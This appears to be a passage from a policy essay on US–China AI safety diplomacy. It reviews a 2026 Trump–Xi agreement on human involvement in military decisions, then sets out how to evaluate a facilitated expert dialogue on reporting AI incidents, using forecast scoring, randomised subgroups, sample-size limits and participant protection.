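The White House said the leaders at the September summit also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese announcement continued to call the subject AI. "Super intelligence" was Trump's preferred term and isn't in the American glossary, so whatever effect the glossary had on the experts, it had not determined how their leaders talked.

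In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Xiao had suggested technical exchanges on safety testing in May, and China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported that experts at a Brookings event recommended them in October. Again, the suggestions came first and could have influenced officials, but officials who wanted to discuss AI risks would probably have thought of testing on their own.

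Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The report does not mention the separate round of AI talks planned for that month.

If Bessent's account is accurate, the two leaders extended the Lima principle far beyond nuclear weapons. Sun Chenghao, one of Xiao's colleagues at Tsinghua, had suggested in May and June that the two countries build on that principle, including by applying it to other strategic weapons. But the Pentagon already required autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", a rule that the American glossary quotes. The American position can therefore again be explained without a workshop's influence.

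What China agreed to is less certain. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua reported that Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control". That aim is broader and vaguer than a rule about starting military operations. A researcher would have to establish that both leaders thought they had made the same agreement before asking whether Chinese experts helped bring it about.

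## How to judge the facilitation of an AI safety dialogue

Outsiders have had to infer the effects of existing AI dialogues from glossaries, joint statements and participants' recollections. Organisers can collect better evidence, including about the facilitator, if they plan an evaluation before their first meeting.

In an invented example, two rival states, Country A and Country B, each allow 12 experts to attend a dialogue on reporting dangerous AI incidents. The experts are engineers from AI companies, computer scientists, lawyers and former officials. They meet in a third country three times in a year, for three days each time. They discuss what one state should tell the other, and how soon, when an AI system does something like breaking into a foreign network without orders. Two outside facilitators run the discussions, and nobody can commit a government to anything.

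People want different things from an evaluation. Shillings and Jones (2021), in *Best Practices in the Measurement and Evaluation of Track Two Dialogues*, mention value for money, the effect on the conflict, and how well particular facilitation techniques work. Good evidence on one may be irrelevant to the others, so the organisers should choose their questions before their measures.

### Success, no effect and harm

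Virtually all the evaluators who gave interviews for *The Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Interventions* said they usually had to work out what a project was trying to achieve before they could start. D'Estrée, Fast and colleagues (2001), in *Changing the Debate about "Success" in Conflict Resolution Efforts*, offer a framework for doing this, and argue for evaluating each process by its own goals. Kyselova and Nadeau (2022), in *The Evaluation of Facilitated Dialogue*, set out its four categories of criteria:

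- Changes in representation include new learning and new ways of framing the problem.
- Changes in relations include empathy and a better climate between the participants.
- Foundations for transfer include documents, structures for putting ideas into practice, and influential participants.
- Foundations for outcome or implementation include networks, new political procedures, and a greater capacity to face future problems together.

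The categories are too broad to use as they stand, since almost any conversation produces some "new learning". For the incident dialogue, the organisers might commit themselves to these definitions:

| Category | Success | No effect | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in representation | Each side describes the other's position at least one point better on a seven-point scale, and predicts its answers more accurately | Participants improve no more than similar experts who stayed at home | Participants become surer of predictions that are no more accurate |
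| Changes in relations | More participants would contact a counterpart about a suspected incident | About as many would as before | Fewer would, or participants advise colleagues to conceal incidents |
| Foundations for transfer | Both sides accept a draft reporting form, and participants explain it to people who handle incidents | The form stays in the participants' files | One side uses what it heard to attack the other's systems, or a participant loses a job for attending |
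| Foundations for implementation | Two companies or agencies adopt the form and practise using it | Nobody adopts it within 18 months, or officials had already planned the same procedure | The procedure spreads false alarms, or officials trust it and stop checking for themselves |

The evaluator should report each row separately, because success in one can cause harm in another. An expert from Country B might learn that Country A cannot detect small incidents, and then advise his government not to disclose them. He would understand Country A better, but his advice would make both countries less safe.

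*Guide for Evaluation of Facilitated Dialogues* (Krasovska and Kyselova, 2026) suggests collecting initial results up to two or three months after the last meeting and long-term results from six months onwards. It warns that tracking results three or four years later may be difficult. Evaluators of the incident dialogue could take measurements before the first meeting, at the start and end of each meeting, and six and 18 months after the last.

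### Measuring what participants learned

Forecasts are the easiest answers to score. Before and after each meeting, every participant privately gives probabilities for about ten events. One event might be that a company in Country B publicly reports, within six months, that one of its AI agents acted outside its instructions. A common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the company makes such a report, someone who said 80% scores 0.04 and someone who said 30% scores 0.49.

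Scoring forecasts for accuracy helps the evaluator avoid counting every change as an improvement. But experts in earlier forecasting projects changed their forecasts only a little, and partly because of the news. The evaluator therefore needs a comparison group of similar experts who did not attend the dialogue but who answer the same questions on the same dates.

Participants can also predict each other's answers, which the evaluator can check the same day. Before and after the meeting, everyone reads about an imaginary incident and says privately whether their own government should tell the other government about it within 24 hours. They then guess how many of the 12 experts on the other side said yes. Suppose eight of Country B's experts say yes both times. If Country A's experts guess three on average before the meeting and seven after it, their average guess goes from five too low to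 one too low. Country B's experts may exaggerate their openness to look responsible, so an accurate guess shows that Country A's experts can predict what they say, not necessarily what they would do.

A third measure tests whether each side can state the other's position in terms the other accepts. Each participant writes 200 words on incident reporting as a member of the other delegation might. Members of that delegation then rate each text from 1 to 7 on how content they would be to have it represent them. Essential Partners (2017), an organisation that runs dialogues, asks participants whether they felt they understood others and felt understood themselves. Those questions are quicker but rely on self-report, whereas the other side judges the written test.

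The raters may become more generous as they get to know the writers. To prevent this, they should rate all the texts together after the last meeting, in random order and without names or dates. A few people from each country who never attended should rate the texts too. If only the participants prefer the later texts, the two delegations may have developed a shared way of talking that would not satisfy anyone at home.

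Before and after the meeting, participants should also write a page on a new incident, saying what their government should do on the first day and how the other government is likely to react. Half of them get a power station scenario first and a hospital scenario second, and the other half get the reverse, so that a difference in difficulty between the scenarios isn't mistaken for learning. People who don't know who wrote each answer, or when, then record whether it gives any reason besides bad faith for the other side's silence, and whether it proposes a step both governments could take.

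Later interviews can show whether any of this lasted. *The Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Interventions* reports that some practitioners said they surveyed participants six, 12 or 18 months after a project, though less thoroughly than at the end. One agency found the later answers a better guide to a project's usefulness, because participants could by then see how it fitted into their daily lives.

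The evaluator should also interview participants' colleagues who did not attend. For example, an incident manager at an AI company could say where she first heard of the draft reporting form. The interviewer should ask about the form before mentioning the dialogue, so as not to suggest the answer.

### Recording what the facilitators do

If these measures improve, a later organiser will want to know what the facilitators did. Published accounts of workshops seldom make this clear, so the facilitators should write down their plan in advance, and observers should record how closely they follow it.

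Two observers can judge the facilitation without recording what anyone says. They time how long the facilitators and each delegation speak. They count the facilitators' questions to each side, the interruptions, the summaries that participants correct, and any solutions the facilitators propose. In a 90-minute session, a facilitator who talks for 30 minutes leaves 60 minutes for 24 people, or two and a half minutes each. That might be reasonable when she is explaining an exercise, but less so when she is meant to help the two sides question each other.

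Equal speaking time isn't always fair, since one delegation may need an interpreter or have more to explain. A count of questions can also mislead, because some questions, such as "Don't you agree that three days is too long?", are arguments. Others, such as "Why would your government wait three days?", may get a useful answer. The observers should count the two kinds separately and compare their tallies.

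In Krasovska and Kyselova's method, facilitators assess themselves and participants complete an anonymous questionnaire covering the same principles. Evaluators then look for questions that the two groups answered differently. If both facilitators think everyone could speak freely but five of Country B's experts disagree, the facilitators have learned something useful even if policy doesn't change. But these answers and the observers' tallies can't show that the facilitators caused an improvement. A facilitator may ask more questions because the discussion is already going well.

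### Separating the facilitators from the meeting

The evaluator can isolate the facilitators' effect by comparing facilitated sessions with otherwise similar sessions chaired by one participant from each side. Co-hosts appear to run at least one existing AI dialogue this way.

An evaluator can alternate facilitated and self-chaired sessions. Every participant then experiences both, so differences between people matter less, and nobody feels that they got the inferior treatment. However, the effects of one session can carry over into the next. Suppose participants ask each other ten questions in a self-chaired session and 16 in a facilitated one. If half of that increase persists the next day, they will ask 13 questions in that day's self-chaired session, and the evaluator will measure a difference of three questions instead of six.

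Carry-over can also make the facilitator look less effective than she is. If a self-chaired session ends in a quarrel, she may have to spend the next one repairing the damage. Leaving months between sessions would help only partly. Rouhana's participants forgot or stopped applying some of what they had learned, but presumably not all of it. Alternating facilitated and self-chaired sessions therefore works better for measuring conduct, such as interruptions, than for measuring belief, because participants can't unlearn the other side's position.

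Assigning facilitators to subgroups at random gives a cleaner test of learning. On the first afternoon of the first meeting, before either facilitator has led a session, the evaluator randomly divides the 24 experts into four groups of six, with three from each side, and draws lots to decide which two groups get a facilitator. Everyone completes the private measures before dinner, when the groups will start discussing their sessions with each other.

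With two facilitated groups and two self-chaired groups, both facilitated groups would outscore both self-chaired groups one time in six even if facilitation did nothing, because there are only six ways to choose two groups out of four.

The evaluator could draw new groups and lots on the second and third afternoons. If the facilitated groups did best all three times, luck would be a poor explanation, since it would produce that result only once in 216 dialogues (6 × 6 × 6). Carry-over would still make the size of the effect hard to estimate, but a consistent difference would be good evidence that the facilitators had some effect.

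In a third design, delayed entry, six randomly chosen experts from each side start in March and the other 12 start in September. All 24 complete the measures in March and August. Comparing the two groups in August shows what the meetings added to the effects of the news.

Like the earlier comparisons with people who stayed at home, delayed entry can't separate the effect of the facilitators from the effect of the meeting itself. It also makes each meeting smaller and leaves no comparison group after September. Either government might refuse to let a lottery decide when its preferred expert attends. But delayed entry is easier to defend than turning people away, since everyone eventually gets a place.

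Drawing lots for subgroups is the best choice for this dialogue because it tests the facilitators directly and lets the organisers keep all 24 experts together for the rest of the meeting. Comparing the participants with similar experts who stay at home can provide a rougher check on whether the meeting itself mattered.

### What 24 people can show

Even with a good design, 24 people are too few to detect most effects. Researchers measure effects in standard deviations, a standard deviation being a measure of how much people's scores vary. They usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect with a test that gives a false alarm only 5% of the time. The number of people needed in each of two groups is then roughly

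n = 16 / d²,

where d is the effect in standard deviations. For an effect of 0.4, this gives 100 people per group. For an effect of 1.2, it gives 11, and a more exact calculation for small groups gives 12.

If 12 experts have a facilitator and 12 do not, the evaluator can reliably detect only an effect of about 1.2 standard deviations or more. An effect that large would put the average facilitated expert above about 88% of the unfacilitated experts. An effect of 0.4 standard deviations would put that expert above about 66% and would be well worth having, but the evaluator would have only about a 15% chance of detecting it.

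With 12 people per group, a difference has to reach about 0.85 standard deviations to pass the usual test of statistical significance. If a facilitator's true effect were 0.4 standard deviations, an evaluator would therefore either find no clear effect or estimate one more than twice its true size. If organisers published only their clear successes, the published estimates would be too high.

A study this small also cannot show that facilitation has no effect. If the two groups differed by 0.1 standard deviations, the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.75 and 0.95, so the study could not distinguish a useful facilitator from a harmful one.

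These calculations assume that each person's score is independent of the others', but people who spend an afternoon in the same group influence one another. If a tenth of the variation in scores comes from which group people were in, twelve people in two groups of six provide about as much information as eight independent people, and twelve in a single group provide about as much as six. The real limit is therefore worse than 1.2.

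The evaluator can gain some precision by adjusting for participants' scores from before the session. If those scores have a correlation of 0.7 with scores afterward, the number of participants needed to detect an effect of 0.4 falls from 100 per group to about 50, which is still far more than one dialogue can supply.

Organisers could pool results from several dialogues if they asked the same questions in each. Without the adjustment for earlier scores, they would need nine dialogues of 24 people to have 100 per group. Baggerman, Cuhadar and Wall (2025), in *Monitoring Dialogue in Conflict-Affected Contexts*, encourage organisers to collect comparable data for a similar reason. A funder of several AI dialogues could make a few shared questions a condition of its grants.

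### Registering signs of transfer

Evidence that ideas reached policy doesn't depend on the number of participants in the same way, because a single document can be informative. But anyone who searches government documents after a dialogue will find something that resembles what participants discussed. The organisers should therefore register in advance what they will look for and where.

Before the first meeting, the organisers could list each government's incident-response rules, the reporting policies of four named AI companies, and any official agreement between the two states. Companies belong on the list because their engineers may notice an incident before any official does. For each document, the organisers would record the current wording and estimate the chance that it will change within 18 months without the dialogue.

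They cannot register in advance the ideas that arise during the dialogue, so after each meeting they should add the exact text of any new proposals and deposit a dated copy with an archive in the third country before participants talk to officials. As with the joint patrols, if officials adopted an obvious idea such as a hotline, that would be weak evidence of the dialogue's influence. It would be much stronger evidence if an official form copied the experts' rule that a state must say within six hours whether a human had ordered the system's action.

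The register should also list the evidence that would count against transfer. For example, the organisers could agree not to claim influence on a procedure if it already appears in a government draft from before the first meeting, or if none of the officials who wrote the procedure had heard of the dialogue.

Krasovska and Kyselova point out that a dialogue's unplanned results can matter more than its planned ones. Kyselova and Nadeau describe outcome harvesting, in which evaluators start from an observed change and work backwards to its causes. An evaluator might find, for instance, that two participants had prevented a false alarm with a phone call. The evaluator should report such a result but label it as unplanned and look harder for other explanations, since nobody said beforehand what would have counted as failure.

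### Protecting participants

An evaluation of this dialogue would collect information that an intelligence service might want. Leaving names off the questionnaires isn't enough to keep answers private when there are only 12 people on each side. Suppose the evaluator publishes an average trust score of 5.0 for Country B's 12 experts, then a corrected average of 5.27 for the 11 who remain after one withdraws. Anyone can work out that the person who withdrew answered 2 (12 × 5.0 is 60, and 11 × 5.27 is about 58).

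The evaluator should not publish separate figures for groups smaller than six, or any figure that would let readers work out a small group's results by subtraction. Participants can label their forms with a code that only they know, so the evaluator can match their answers over time without holding a list of names. They should type their answers, because colleagues may recognise their handwriting.

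Some information is too dangerous to collect. No participant should have to estimate, even in private, the chance that their own country's safeguards will fail. Krasovska and Kyselova suggest that facilitators keep a confidential journal of the changes they notice, with dates and names. That may suit a dialogue about repairing local infrastructure, but in an AI safety dialogue, border officers could copy a journal in which the facilitator has written that a named engineer has begun to doubt his government.

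More than half of the evaluators in *The Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Interventions* stressed the need to settle who owns the data and the final report, and they felt they should tell interviewees who would see the interview notes. In this dialogue, the two delegations, the facilitators and the funder should not see individual answers. Participants should be able to withdraw their answers. The evaluator should ask a participant's permission before contacting any of their colleagues, because doing so reveals that the participant attended. If security officials question someone about the dialogue, the evaluator should stop collecting data until the participants decide whether to continue.

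### Translation and independence

A question can mean different things in two languages. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so a question about "AI safety" might lead one expert to think of a faulty model and another of a foreign attack. Describing a concrete event in the question avoids much of this confusion. One translator should translate each question, and a second who has not seen the original should translate it back, so that the evaluator can compare the result with the original.

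Participants should write in their own language. Some coders should read both languages and score a sample of answers in the original and in translation, to check that translation doesn't make one side seem more thoughtful. People in one country may also be more reluctant to choose the ends of a scale, so comparing how much each delegation changed is safer than comparing their average scores.

More than half of the funders and half of the practitioners in *The Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Interventions* preferred outside evaluators, whom they considered less partial. But outsiders may not understand dialogue. Krasovska and Kyselova want evaluators and facilitators to trust each other, work as a team and adapt the questionnaires together.

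That advice is sensible when the main aim is to help facilitators improve, but riskier when a funder will use the result to decide whether to rehire them. A reasonable compromise is to let the facilitators comment on the questions before the first meeting but give them no say in the analysis. The evaluator's fee should not depend on the result. The contract should also guarantee the right to publish a summary that identifies nobody, because otherwise the organisers could keep a disappointing evaluation private.

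### Would people still speak freely?

Many organisers would share Rouhana's worry that questionnaires intrude on the conversation. An expert who knows that someone will code his answers may give the answers he thinks a reasonable person should give. He may also wonder whether the dialogue is meant to collect data rather than to help prevent a disaster.

The objection is convincing against recording the sessions, but weaker against a 20-minute form that participants complete alone before the first session and after the last. Participants are used to thinking about who might hear of their remarks, so a form that nobody in their delegation will see may be the only place where they can be frank. In the final interviews, the evaluator can ask whether the forms or observers kept anyone from saying something, and drop whichever did before the next series.

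Kyselova and Nadeau mention asking questions casually during a group briefing, so that participants don't feel like research subjects. This would be a mistake between rival states, because anyone who later learned that a friendly conversation had been part of an evaluation might reasonably suspect it had served other purposes too. Krasovska and Kyselova recommend telling participants that the evaluation concerns the dialogue and not them or their views. That isn't quite accurate here, because the evaluator studies their views to judge the dialogue. Participants should hear exactly what the evaluator will collect and why.

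### A version without questionnaires

Some delegations will refuse all questionnaires. The organisers can still define success and harm in advance, keep the register of documents and write down the facilitators' plan, because none of this requires anything from the participants. If the delegations accept observers, the observers can time how long each side speaks without noting names or content.

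The test of understanding can be part of the agenda. At the start of the first meeting, each delegation states the other's position on incident reporting aloud, and the other side corrects it until satisfied. They repeat this at the start of each later meeting with a new incident, and the facilitators record only the number of corrections. If Country A needs nine corrections at the first meeting, six at the second and three at the third, its experts have probably come to understand Country B better and remembered some of it between meetings. The number may also have fallen because Country B became less demanding, so a few of its experts who did not attend should hear the final version and say whether they would accept it.

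If the delegations agree, they can draw lots to decide which later sessions they chair themselves. The observers can then compare interruptions and speaking time with and without a facilitator, though the same carry-over problem applies.

Six and 18 months after the last meeting, the evaluator checks the registered documents and interviews the officials and engineers who wrote them. If participants consent, the evaluator can also ask whether they contacted each other after a real incident. For example, if an AI agent from Country A were found in a hospital network in Country B, a call between two participants that afternoon would be better evidence that the dialogue was useful than any score from its last day.
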